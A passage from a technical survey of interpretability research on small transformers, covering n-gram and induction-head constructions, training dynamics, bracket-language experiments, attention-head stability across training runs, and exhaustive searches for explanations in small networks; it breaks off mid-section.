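In the three-layer network, the first layer computes u, the second computes v and the third compares them. Computing v does not require u, so the heads that compute u and v can also be in the same layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that this gives a two-layer network with two heads in the first layer and one in the second.

The same paper then removes the second head. The remaining head in the first layer computes v, and the feed-forward layers derive u from it. The two vectors cover almost the same symbols: u lacks the oldest symbol in v, includes the newest one, and gives each symbol they share three times the weight. Hence

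$$u_n = 3v_n - \frac{3^k}{C}\,e_{x_{n-k}} + \frac{1}{C}\,e_{x_n}.$$

(The paper's own formula divides $3v_n$ by C once too often, but the line after it is correct.)

The newest symbol is in the residual stream, so the only unknown is the oldest one, $x_{n-k}$. Its entry in v is at least $3^{k-1}/C$. The other positions together contribute at most $(3^{k-1}-1)/2C$, which is less than half as much. The feed-forward network subtracts this upper bound from every entry, and ReLU sets every entry to zero except the oldest symbol's. Layer normalization rescales that entry to 1. With powers of 2, the oldest symbol would still have the largest entry, but the margin could be much smaller.

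At position 11 of the example, the two preceding symbols are b and a, so $v_{11}$ = (0.25, 0.75). The feed-forward network identifies b as the older one. Tripling $v_{11}$ gives (0.75, 2.25), subtracting 9/4 from the entry for b gives (0.75, 0), and adding 1/4 for the newest symbol, b, gives (0.75, 0.25). This is the vector a second head would have computed.

"Two layers" counts only attention layers. The one-head network also has three feed-forward layers between its two attention layers, or two if layer normalization is also applied to the queries and keys. The two-head network needs two feed-forward layers, or none if layer normalization is applied in the same way. As with the stored table, feed-forward layers do part of the computation that attention would otherwise do.

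### Size and precision

The table compares the constructions for an alphabet of S symbols and a prompt of length T. It gives the number of bits up to a constant factor. With this precision, the error in the estimated probabilities is at most proportional to 1/T.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads in the first layer | Vector length | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per symbol | 2 | k | (k+2)S + k + 1 | log T |
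| Doubling | 1 + ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ | 1 | at most 2k(S+1) + S | log T |
| u and v in successive layers | 3 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |
| u and v in one layer | 2 | 2 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |
| v from attention, u from feed-forward layers | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |

The last three networks use fewer heads or layers by encoding the history in the digits of a few numbers, so the precision they need grows with k. The rescaled vectors of two different histories are at least $1/3^k$ apart, so their cosine similarity is at most $1 - 1/(2 \cdot 9^k)$. For k = 8, this guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻⁸ between the cosine similarity and 1, so the network must multiply its scores by a similarly large factor. These networks still need much less precision than Svete and Cotterell's averaging head, which needs a number of bits proportional to T.

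*What One Cannot, Two Can* also counts parameters. It gives $9(6S+3)^2 + (S+T)(6S+3)$ for the one-head network and the same expression with 15 in place of 9 for the three-layer one. For Nichani and colleagues' network with k heads the count is

$$(k + (k+1)^2)(S+T)^2 + T(S+T).$$

With S = 10, T = 200 and k = 8, the three networks have about 49,000, 73,000 and 4 million parameters.

The last figure overstates how many parameters the extra heads need. Nichani and colleagues use a "disentangled" transformer, which appends each head's output to the vector instead of adding it, and give every position in the prompt its own one-hot vector. Most of their parameters come from these choices. In this example, the vectors in Rajaraman and colleagues' slot network have 109 entries, compared with 63 in the one-head network, but for k up to 3 the slot network's vectors are shorter.

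### Why one layer is not enough

A single layer can compute any n-gram model with a stored table, but it cannot efficiently count n-grams in the prompt. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove this limit even for k = 1 in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, using a communication complexity argument.

Suppose Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants one of them. Alice can send Bob only one message and doesn't know which bit he wants, so the message must be at least as long as the list. Sanford and colleagues show that a small one-layer network for the induction task would let Alice send a shorter message. They put a marker from Bob before each of Alice's bits, "?" for the bit he wants and 0 for the others, and add another "?" at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the string is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The symbol after the previous "?" is 0, so a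 network that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob wants.

In the first layer, the key and value at a position depend only on the position and the symbol there. Alice can therefore calculate what her bits contribute to each head without knowing Bob's markers. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight, and Bob adds the contribution of his markers. With h heads, vectors of m entries and p bits per number, her message has roughly hmp bits. The message cannot be shorter than her list of bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to the length of the prompt.

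In a two-layer network, h and m can stay constant while p grows with the logarithm of the length, so the one-layer network has to be exponentially larger. The argument for one layer allows any position codes and any computation after the attention step, so a better feed-forward network would not help. It does not extend to a second layer, because by then each of Alice's positions may contain a copy of Bob's marker. One layer has difficulty because a counting head has to choose positions by the tokens before them, whereas a head that works with a stored table always reads the same distances back.

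For prompts of ordinary length, however, such bounds exclude little. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a related one for k = 3, which also covers layer normalization:

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3,$$

where H is the number of heads and d the length of the vectors. For a prompt of 3,000 symbols, 16-bit numbers and one head, this requires only d ≥ 61. That a one-layer network is hard to train on this task is a separate, empirical finding: the one-layer networks of Edelman and colleagues did not reach the bigram solution.

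### What trained networks do with one head or several

Trained networks have learned both ways of collecting the history, and which one they learn seems to depend on the number of heads. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sequences in which each symbol depends on two or three earlier ones, not always the nearest. Each head in the first layer learned to read one of these positions, as in the construction with k heads.

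*What One Cannot, Two Can* reports a different pattern in a two-layer, single-head network trained on third-order chains over two symbols. In the first layer, attention increases from one to three places back and drops to zero beyond that. The second layer attends mostly to the positions that an ideal counting head would select. This fits the construction with u and v, but the attention maps cannot show whether the weights are close to powers of 3, or whether the feed-forward layers compute u as the proof does. Patching the feed-forward output at the last position could test this.

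Experiments have given different results on how much a single head can learn. Edelman and colleagues found that their single-head networks did no better than bigram statistics, even when the data depended on a longer history. Rajaraman and colleagues trained single-head networks for longer and reached low error for k up to 4 with two layers. With three layers they succeeded up to k = 8, the largest value they tried.

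A likely reason is that Edelman and colleagues' networks used only attention, while Rajaraman and colleagues' also had feed-forward layers and layer normalization. Under the assumption about attention patterns described above, an attention-only network with one head per layer cannot form the required induction head for k ≥ 4 with two layers, or for k ≥ 6 with three. The trained networks exceeded both limits, so they must have used their nonlinear parts, attention that depends on the symbols, or some mechanism other than an induction head. The length of training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

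That assumption is only partly realistic. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained an attention-only network on first-order chains, its first layer attended almost entirely to the previous symbol, whatever the input. For larger k, the attention patterns varied somewhat with the input.

### Stages of learning

Networks learn these mechanisms in distinct stages. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on first-order chains with two or three symbols and compared their predictions with those of simple strategies throughout training. The networks first predicted all symbols with equal probability. They then learned to use the frequencies of single symbols in the prompt, and stayed close to this unigram strategy for a long time. The error then fell quickly as they switched to bigram counts. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to the symbols that had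 followed earlier copies of the current one. A network with three heads per layer, trained on trigram data, went through the same stages in the same order, plus one more.

The unigram stage seems to delay learning of the bigram solution more than it helps. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-symbol frequencies carried no information, the networks learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data.

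They also found that, shortly before the switch, the first layer began to attend more to positions an odd number of places back, although only the position one place back is useful. Their analysis of a simplified model predicts this pattern as a by-product of the gradient. Someone who inspected the network at that point could easily look for a purpose that the pattern doesn't have.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar sudden drop on another in-context task, after which the network was 99.99 percent accurate. The drop coincided with the formation of induction heads in the second layer. To test whether the first-layer heads also contributed to the answer directly, the experimenters removed those heads' outputs but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The same removal had a larger effect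 earlier in training, so the first-layer heads had at first contributed to the prediction directly and later did so almost entirely through the second layer.

Similar heads appear on less regular data. In *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), each prompt consists of strings from a new formal language, and transformers succeed by forming higher-order induction heads, which the paper calls n-gram heads. Adding such heads by hand also improved models of natural text with about 340 million parameters. The transformer's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, fell by 6.7 percent, so ordinary training had not made full use of the mechanism at that size.

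### Proofs about simplified training

Three of these papers also prove that gradient descent finds an induction head, but each proof covers a simplified network and, in effect, only k = 1.

Edelman and colleagues analyse a model without softmax that has one parameter per distance in the first layer and a single matrix in the second. Two steps of gradient descent can reach the bigram solution if the second step uses specially chosen, more informative chains. The first step mainly moves the second layer towards the right comparison, and the first layer gets a useful signal only after that. Their full transformers learn in a similar order, though the pattern is less clear.

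Nichani and colleagues keep the softmax but fix most of the weights at zero or at their ideal values, following the pattern they saw in trained networks. They train the first layer, then the second, and prove that the first layer learns to attend to the right position. The gradient for attention from one position to another depends on how much information the two symbols share. A symbol shares the most information with the one it directly depends on, so attention to that position grows fastest. With several heads, each would have to learn to attend to a different position, and they leave the analysis of how that happens to future work.

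The result in *What One Cannot, Two Can* includes feed-forward layers, but assumes they already compute u correctly. The only trainable parameters are one number for each distance in the first layer and one scale for the second layer's scores. Training again has two stages, the first without layer normalization. The error then approaches the minimum as the prompt gets longer. For larger k, the paper proves that its two-layer, one-head network exists, but not that training from a random start would find it.

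### Partial matches

Trained networks also differ from all these constructions in what they compute. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, inspected the heads of networks trained on second-order chains with five symbols. One was a standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and layer normalization. As in the construction with k heads, its first layer had one head that read one place back and another that read two places back, and its second layer compared histories. Unlike in that construction, the matching head also gave some weight to positions where only one of the two symbols in the history agreed.

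In their formula, each matching symbol multiplies a position's weight by $e^\beta$. In "abbabaabbab", the two symbols before positions 3, 6 and 9 both match the final "ab". One symbol matches for positions 4, 8 and 10, and neither matches for positions 5, 7 and 11. If $e^\beta$ = 5, the weights for two, one and no matches are in the ratio 25 to 5 to 1. The weights add up to 36 for a and 57 for b, so P(a) is about 0.39, compared with 1/3 from the plain count. As β grows, the estimate approaches the plain count.

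This is useful because exact matches are rare in short prompts. Classical n-gram models handled this similarly, by mixing estimates from longer and shorter histories. The best β depends on the length of the prompt. A matching symbol should multiply the weight by about 8 in a prompt of 64 symbols and by about 83 in one of 1,000, according to D'Angelo and colleagues' approximate formula for imitating one added count per symbol.

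Another solution is to put a BOS token at the start of the prompt. If the matching head always gives BOS a fixed amount of weight, and the vector of BOS is spread equally over all symbols, BOS adds the same constant to every count. With one added count per symbol, P(a) in the example is 0.4, almost the same as with partial matches. When the rows of the table were independent of each other, networks trained without BOS relied on partial matches, while those trained with BOS relied on exact matches and the added constant. Both came close to the best possible predictions, so their outputs were nearly the same.

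D'Angelo and colleagues also tried tables in which histories with the same newest symbol tend to have similar rows. Partial matches are then informative, and the networks used them even with BOS. They gave more weight to a match in the newest symbol than to one in the older symbol, which fits the structure of the data but has not been proven optimal.

The evidence for the standard transformer consists of attention maps and predictions. For the disentangled networks, which have no feed-forward layers, D'Angelo and colleagues could also read the comparison directly from the second layer's weights. In all these networks, the first-layer heads read the same two positions. The scores in the second layer determine whether the network counts exact matches, mixes in partial ones or adds a constant, so finding an induction head is not enough to tell which probabilities the network computes.

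## Training experiments on bracket languages and n-gram models

Many different networks can store the same n-gram table, but training might always produce the same one. Two kinds of experiment are relevant to this possibility. In one, researchers train networks on strings of brackets, where theory also allows many solutions, and compare the networks' attention patterns. In the other, they train networks on random n-gram models and measure how well the networks fit them.

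Wen, Liu and colleagues reported the bracket experiments in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component at a time, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix. Their theorems still hold, but their experiments are weaker evidence about current models because the networks were tiny even for 2023.

### Bracket languages

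A Dyck language consists of all strings of correctly matched brackets. With two types of bracket, "[()]" belongs to the language but "([)]" does not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Wen and colleagues limit the depth to a maximum D and generate strings at random. The next bracket opens with probability q and otherwise closes, except that it must open at depth 0 and close at depth D.

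An opening bracket can be of any type, but a closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After "[()()()", the only possible closing bracket is "]", no matter how many copies of "()" follow the "[". The opening bracket to be matched can therefore be further back than any fixed window, so no n-gram model can generate this language. Results for bracket languages apply to n-gram models only by analogy.

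Programs that check brackets usually keep a stack, a list from which they remove the newest entry first. An attention head could do something similar by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen stack-like patterns in trained transformers and had built a two-layer transformer that works this way. Wen and colleagues ask whether training normally produces this mechanism.

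### The balance condition

Their main theorem concerns two-layer networks with a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position records only the type and depth of the bracket there. This restriction does not weaken their conclusion, because lifting it can only add solutions. In the second layer, a head attends to all brackets so far, and layer normalization rescales the head's output to length 1.

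Suppose the network has just read a closing bracket z at a depth of at least 1. Let o be an earlier opening bracket and c the closing bracket that matches it. If z gives them the scores $s_z(o)$ and $s_z(c)$, together they contribute

$$e^{s_z(o)}\,v_o + e^{s_z(c)}\,v_c$$

to the head's output, where $v_o$ and $v_c$ are their values. (The softmax denominator is the same for all brackets, so the rescaling removes it.) A matched pair has no influence on what may come next, so this contribution should be zero. That requires

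$$v_c = -e^{s_z(o)-s_z(c)}\,v_o.$$

The values do not depend on z, so for every matching pair, the difference between the two scores, $s_z(o) - s_z(c)$, is the same for all closing brackets z. This is the balance condition.

For instance, if o gets three times the weight of c, and $v_c = -3v_o$, the two cancel. They also cancel when another closing bracket gives o a weight of 6 and c a weight of 2, but weights of 6 and 3 would leave $-3v_o$.

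The proof that a perfect network must satisfy this condition resembles the pumping lemma, a classical argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string any number of times. For example, the only possible closing bracket is "]" after "[()" and ")" after "(()". Appending β more copies of "()" to each string does not change the correct continuations.

If each pair leaves some non-zero remainder u, the head's output before rescaling is w + βu, where w comes from the original string. After rescaling it is

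$$\frac{w + \beta u}{\lVert w + \beta u \rVert},$$

which approaches $u/\lVert u \rVert$ as β grows. But u depends only on the inserted pair and the last bracket, which are the same for both strings. The network's predictions for the two strings therefore become more and more alike, although one needs "]" and the other ")". A network that predicts perfectly at every length must have u = 0.

Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, balanced scores are enough, given suitable values and a six-layer feed-forward network after the head. After "[(()", the inner pair cancels, and the head's output contains one component for "[" at depth 1 and another for "(" at depth 2. The feed-forward network reads the current depth, 2, from the residual stream and picks "(". The head combines the components and the feed-forward network selects the relevant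 one, much as in Svete and Cotterell's construction with an averaging head.

With two types of bracket and D = 4, the condition leaves 56 of the 96 attention scores free. Counting each depth separately, there are eight kinds of opening bracket and eight kinds of closing bracket to attend to. Only the six kinds of closing bracket with a depth of at least 1 need to attend, which gives 6 × 16 = 96 scores. For each of the eight matching pairs, the difference between the opening bracket's score and the closing bracket's score must be the same for all six, which gives 8 × 5 = 40 equations.

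### Uniform attention is enough

All the scores can be zero, since the differences are then zero too. Zero scores produce uniform attention, in which each position gives the same weight to itself and every earlier position, so the attention maps contain no information about brackets. Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer transformer can generate the language with uniform attention.

The first layer then has to find the depth by averaging. Opening brackets can contribute 1 and closing brackets −1 to one entry, while a start symbol contributes 1 to a separate entry. After "[(()", the average over five positions is 2/5 in the first entry and 1/5 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives the depth, 2, and this works for strings of any length. Without the start symbol, the network could not distinguish "[" from "[[", because the averages and the last symbols are identical. The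 construction also works in practice. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights to be uniform and trained the rest, the networks were over 99 percent accurate.

In these networks, layer normalization acts on the head's output alone. Wen and colleagues explain that GPT-style models add the residual stream before normalizing. The unmatched brackets' share of an average shrinks as the string grows, and normalization no longer restores it once the residual stream has been added. In GPT-style models, balance is therefore still necessary but in general not sufficient at every length.

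The second qualification concerns networks that are only nearly perfect. For those, Wen and colleagues prove that the remainder from each pair must shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the length of the training strings. But the theorem assumes a loss below

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N}\varepsilon,$$

where k is the number of bracket types and ε is small. With k = 2, D = 4 and q = 0.5, the theorem applies from N = 33, and the loss must then be below 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The bound is so strict because the network has to be nearly right on even the rarest string. No ordinary training run gets there, so for trained networks the condition is a guide to what to measure and not a guarantee.

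### Pruning a random network

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. They show that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can almost certainly be pruned to closely approximate any given smaller transformer on inputs of bounded size. If the smaller transformer has L layers, the random one needs 4L, and its width grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

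This works because a network can add up many random weights. Pruning can't change their values, but it can keep only those whose sum is close to a target. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, and at least one usually has a sum very close to the target. In the proof, two random layers stand in for each layer of the small network, and the other 2L layers pass their input on almost unchanged.

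The identity layers can sit at any depth, so any single weight matrix in the random network can belong to a layer that does nothing. This means that for any two small transformers, however different, the network can be pruned to approximate either one while leaving that matrix the same, so examining the matrix alone wouldn't show which transformer the pruned network approximates.

The theorem is conclusive about what is possible, but it is a weak guide to trained networks. The proof uses deliberately chosen prunings, not ones produced by gradient descent. The shared matrix is also a special case because its layer contributes nothing, which an ablation would quickly reveal. Finally, the theorem covers only one matrix at a time, while what a network computes depends on all its matrices together.

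The n-gram constructions also show that no single matrix identifies the function a network computes, this time with matrices that contribute to the computation. The 4-gram network differs from its trigram variant only in the output matrix, and networks with the same output matrix can differ in which symbols their heads fetch. Experiments are needed to determine whether a matrix is informative about the function across trained networks.

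### Attention patterns after training

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, using two types of bracket nested at most 4 deep. All of the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy on strings like those in training. Most did not have stack-like attention patterns, and the patterns varied with the random initialization, the learning rate and the position codes.

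To measure the variation, they subtracted one network's attention map from another's and summed the squares of the entries in the result. They averaged this sum over networks from 40 random initializations, using the string "]](((())))".

| Networks | Average attention variation |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with position codes | 2.20 |
| Standard training, without position codes | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
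| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues take the first two figures, which are close to the random one, as evidence that different initializations lead to very different heads. Heads can differ by more than the random baseline, though, because random patterns spread their weight over many positions and so differ from each other only moderately. If two heads each put all the weight in one row of the map on a single position, and the positions differ, that row alone contributes 2.

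The variation was much larger on strings that may leave brackets open, at 11.92 with position codes and 14.51 without. Some heads attended mainly to the current position and others mainly to the first. This is better evidence of variety than a value near the baseline, because every head concentrates its attention, but not all on the same position.

The variation also differs greatly between layers. In a further set of experiments, with a slightly different architecture and a random baseline of 3.33, the first layer's variation was never above 0.23, so training reached nearly the same first layer every time. The variation ranged from about 5 to 9 in the second layer and from about 24 to 26 in the third. First-layer attention in the three-layer networks was close to uniform, which is what a network needs to compute the depth by averaging.

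The balance condition allows the constrained networks a wide choice of attention patterns, yet their variation was only 0.24. The range of patterns allowed by the theory can therefore be wider than the range that training produces. Wen and colleagues suggest that the constraints steer training towards similar solutions. The patterns did change when they altered the learning rate or the way the first layer encodes type and depth.

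Networks with different attention patterns can use the same mechanism. Every balanced network cancels the matched pairs and reads off the remaining bracket at the current depth. Changing the 56 free scores changes the attention map and the relative sizes of the components, but not this procedure. Wen and colleagues did not patch or ablate the networks to test whether they work the same way, but they say their results are compatible with a circuit-level understanding of a particular model.

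Clear attention patterns can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to output the string it had read, which it did with over 96 percent accuracy. Some heads attended neatly to closing brackets or to one particular type, even though copying needs no information from other positions, since the residual stream already contains the symbol.

### Agreement on short strings only

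The trained networks were far less reliable on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, so they had not found a perfect solution. Some of the variety among them may therefore exist because they compute different functions that happen to agree on short strings.

Wen and colleagues used the pumping argument to improve the training. Putting a balanced string in front of another string should not change any later prediction. They therefore added a penalty,

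$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(s \mid p_r s) - T(s) \rVert^2,$$

where $p_r$ is a block of r nested pairs of brackets, T(s) stands for the network's outputs on s, and $T(s \mid p_r s)$ for its outputs on the same symbols when $p_r$ comes first. The penalty made networks with a minimal first layer more balanced and more accurate on long strings. With standard training, less balanced networks also tended to do worse on long strings, but only when the test strings were complete. On strings with open brackets this correlation disappeared, although the penalty still helped.

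Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined such hidden disagreements in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of a single type of bracket. In the training data, every string with equally many opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a network could learn either to check the nesting or just to compare the two counts. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but are not correctly nested. The networks varied in depth, number of heads, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random seed, and all were at least 99 percent accurate on data similar to the training data.

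On 1,000 strings like "())(", the networks fell into a few distinct groups rather than a continuum. One group applied the nesting rule and another the counting rule. A small third group, all one-layer networks trained without weight decay, based its answers on whether the first bracket was an opening one. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones learned either the nesting or the counting rule, depending partly on the random seed.

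In some networks, a head's attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and Li and colleagues could predict this from attention on ordinary strings alone.

Heads whose presence predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule did not always help it do so. Li and colleagues replaced all attention patterns with uniform ones, which Wen and colleagues had proved can suffice for checking brackets. Networks whose heads always attended to the offending positions then followed the nesting rule less well. But networks with a more common type of head, which attends to offending positions only if the last position is one too, followed it better, so that type had hindered the rule even though its presence predicted it. On ordinary strings the same ablation lowered accuracy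 by only 0.6 percent on average, so testing on those alone would have missed both effects.

This qualifies the case against myopic methods. Across a population of trained networks, a pattern in one head can be a useful sign of what the whole network does, even if the same pattern could in theory occur in a network that does something else. But establishing this requires first training many comparable networks and determining their behaviour, which is hardly practical for large language models.

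### Learning random n-gram models

Svete and colleagues generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and trained transformers on them. The strings averaged about 40 symbols. The transformers had either one layer or n layers, and either one head or n heads per layer, which covers the arrangements in both of Svete and Cotterell's main constructions. Some used softmax attention and others used sparsemax.

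They measured the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the n-gram model p and the trained transformer q:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The sum runs over all strings and is zero exactly when the two models are weakly equivalent, so it measures how far a network is from the weak equivalence that the constructions achieve. Svete and colleagues could only estimate it from 30,000 test strings, and small estimates are sometimes slightly negative.

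The experiments used two main kinds of n-gram model. In the first, each row of the table is drawn independently, so knowing one row does not help predict another. In the second, the rows share parameters. Each symbol has a vector of 16 numbers, and one matrix turns the concatenated vectors of the history into scores for the next symbol, so each position in the history adds its own contribution to the scores. A transformer can compute such a model directly from its slots, without a read-out unit for every history.

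For n = 6, the best network or estimator of each type had the following divergences.

| Method | 8 symbols, arbitrary | 8 symbols, shared | 12 symbols, arbitrary | 12 symbols, shared | 16 symbols, arbitrary | 16 symbols, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with smoothing | 3.04 | 2.36 | 17.34 | 2.45 | 50.35 | 3.11 |
| Log-linear model | 101.42 | 21.96 | 109.60 | 27.10 | 117.83 | 28.37 |
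| Neural n-gram model | 60.87 | 1.50 | 79.77 | 1.43 | 90.01 | 1.63 |
| Transformer | 67.06 | 4.63 | 77.95 | 2.80 | 86.38 | 3.68 |

Smoothing gives some probability to symbols that never followed a history in the training data. The log-linear model adds up contributions from one-hot symbols, and the neural n-gram model is a small feed-forward network whose only input is the history.

Transformers learned the tables with shared parameters well but the arbitrary ones badly. With 16 symbols, some of the difficulty is a lack of data. There are about a million histories and only about two million training symbols, so estimating the table by counting fails too. But with eight symbols, there are only 32,768 histories, each observed around 60 times on average. Counting then almost recovers the table, while the transformer's divergence is 67, well over 1 per symbol.

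The constructions suggest that the reason may be size, since their read-out needs a unit for every history and these transformers had hidden vectors of 512 entries. The results for n = 4 fit this explanation. With eight symbols there are exactly 512 histories, and the transformer's divergence was only 0.18. It rose to 4.68 for 1,728 histories and 10.98 for 4,096, although counting still did well on both. But larger tables are harder for other reasons too, and all the networks trained for just ten passes over the data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

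When the rows share parameters, transformers can handle far larger n-gram models. For n = 12 and 256 symbols, there are more than 10²⁶ histories. The best transformer had a divergence of about 34, compared with 90 for counting and 11 for the neural n-gram model. The neural n-gram model has the advantage of looking only at a fixed window of recent symbols.

Svete and colleagues then used a linear regression to see what predicts the divergence across all runs. They standardized the predictors so that the coefficients are comparable. A negative coefficient means that the fit improves as the predictor increases.

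| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Order n | 0.63 |
| Size of the alphabet | 0.28 |
| Rank of the output matrix | 0.17 |
| Entropy of the n-gram model | −0.05 |
| Dense shared vectors instead of one-hot symbols | −1.28 |
| Number of layers | −0.33 |
| Number of heads | −0.15 |
| Sparsemax instead of softmax | −0.06 |

More layers and more heads are both associated with a better fit, as expected from the constructions, and the regression explains about two thirds of the variation. Layers have the larger coefficient, but this does not show that trained networks pass symbols from layer to layer. An extra layer also adds a feed-forward network, which could help with the read-out, whereas extra heads in such models normally just divide the existing width.

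Sparsemax has a small effect overall but a larger one for high orders. With 256 symbols, it lowered the divergence from 6.5 to 5.6 for n = 4 and from 48 to 34 for n = 12. This agrees with the idea that a network benefits from ignoring irrelevant symbols completely, although these experiments used bounded position codes, while the exact construction for sparse attention uses unbounded ones.

These experiments measure only fit. Svete and colleagues did not examine how their networks work inside, so the results don't show which construction, if any, a network learned. A network with n layers and n heads could use any of the constructions or a mixture. A natural next experiment would be to patch intermediate positions, as in the 4-gram example, in the networks with a low divergence.

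### Attention heads across training runs

More recently, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads between repeated training runs on ordinary text. They trained small GPT-like models in 26 configurations, running each configuration with two, four or eight layers 50 times and each twelve-layer configuration five times. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention maps in the same layer of another run. This ignores the order of heads within a layer, which is a trivial difference.

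In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity dipped in the middle layers across architectures, and the dip was larger in deeper models. It remained when Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers. Training with AdamW, a common method that includes weight decay, made heads in the deeper models considerably more alike but barely changed how well the models predicted text. How much heads vary therefore depends on training details that can't be inferred from the models' output.

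A similarity of 0.70 is hard to judge on its own. The first position in a text can only attend to itself, so all maps are identical there, and picking the best match raises the figure further. This may partly explain why similarity fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The measure also has the general weaknesses of attention maps.

The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues used a different measure for this comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The finding makes sense given the n-gram constructions, where the two-layer copying network and its direct counterpart have different heads but the same residual streams.

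The layer where a head appears can also vary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of language models with several published training runs. These heads emerged at consistent times in training, but their layers varied. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer. Both the copying network and induction heads rely on previous-token heads, so finding one does not show what the model uses it for.

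In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) traced such a difference to the initial weights. A three-layer network with one head per layer can form an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The initialization determined which pair formed it, sometimes with a sharp boundary between outcomes. Weights outside a circuit could help it form by inhibiting a competing circuit, so the size of a circuit's own initial weights did not reliably predict whether it would form.

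### Many mechanisms or a few

Musat and colleagues' three circuits are the same mechanism in three places. This is the most serious objection to treating differences between training runs as differences in mechanism, because training may favour a few mechanisms and implement them in many superficially different ways. Their theory supports this possibility for a simplified class of tasks and networks. They prove that once the weights lie in a small space of simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position", gradient descent keeps them there. For a two-layer network, this space has 28 dimensions. They do not prove that training from other starting points must reach this space, although it did in their experiments.

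A similar dispute has arisen over arithmetic and other simple tasks. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes 2023 research that found qualitatively different solutions to the same task, and a 2025 reply that some of these are the same algorithm with different weights and neurons. The paper also reports that transformers learn two algorithms for sorting, only one of which works on longer inputs.

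"A few" can therefore still mean more than one. In the sorting and bracket experiments, the most important differences were between networks that give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere. New inputs can reveal those differences without an examination of the networks' internals, but they cannot distinguish weakly equivalent networks, which give the same outputs on every input. It is still unknown whether training on an n-gram model produces both a copying network and one that reads each position directly, because the experiments that varied the seed did not use stored n-gram tables, and the one that used such tables did not examine the mechanism.

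## Exhaustive searches for explanations in small networks

Even if training always produced the same network, several explanations of how it works might pass researchers' tests. If the network is small enough, researchers can check this by trying every explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for multilayer perceptrons, which have fully connected layers and no attention. The networks had learned Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

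### Criteria for a valid explanation

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can look for either one first.

The strategy "where-then-what" starts with a circuit, which can be any set of neurons and connections that contains a path from the inputs to the output. The circuit error on a set of inputs X is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} [\,S(x) = g(x)\,],$$

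where S(x) is the circuit's output when it runs alone, g(x) is the full network's output, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal. (Running the circuit alone amounts to zero-ablating everything else.) A circuit with an error of zero is perfect. The next step is to interpret it by giving each neuron a logic gate and a threshold above which its activation counts as true. The interpretation must be consistent: applying a neuron's gate to the truth values of the neurons before it has to give the truth value read off the neuron itself.

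The strategy "what-then-where" starts with an algorithm, here a Boolean formula, and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test is an interchange intervention, carried out on the network and the formula at once. For a base input b and a source input s, we run both on b, but give one intermediate variable the value it has on s, and do the same with the neurons assigned to that variable. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree:

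$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} [\,\text{formula}_{s \to b} = \text{network}_{s \to b}\,]$$

An alignment between formula and network is perfect if the IIA is 1 for every intermediate variable.

Two explanations are incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If both meet a criterion, we cannot use that criterion to choose between them.

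### Two explanations of the same weights

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see how this happens. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and its output counts as true if y is above 0.5:

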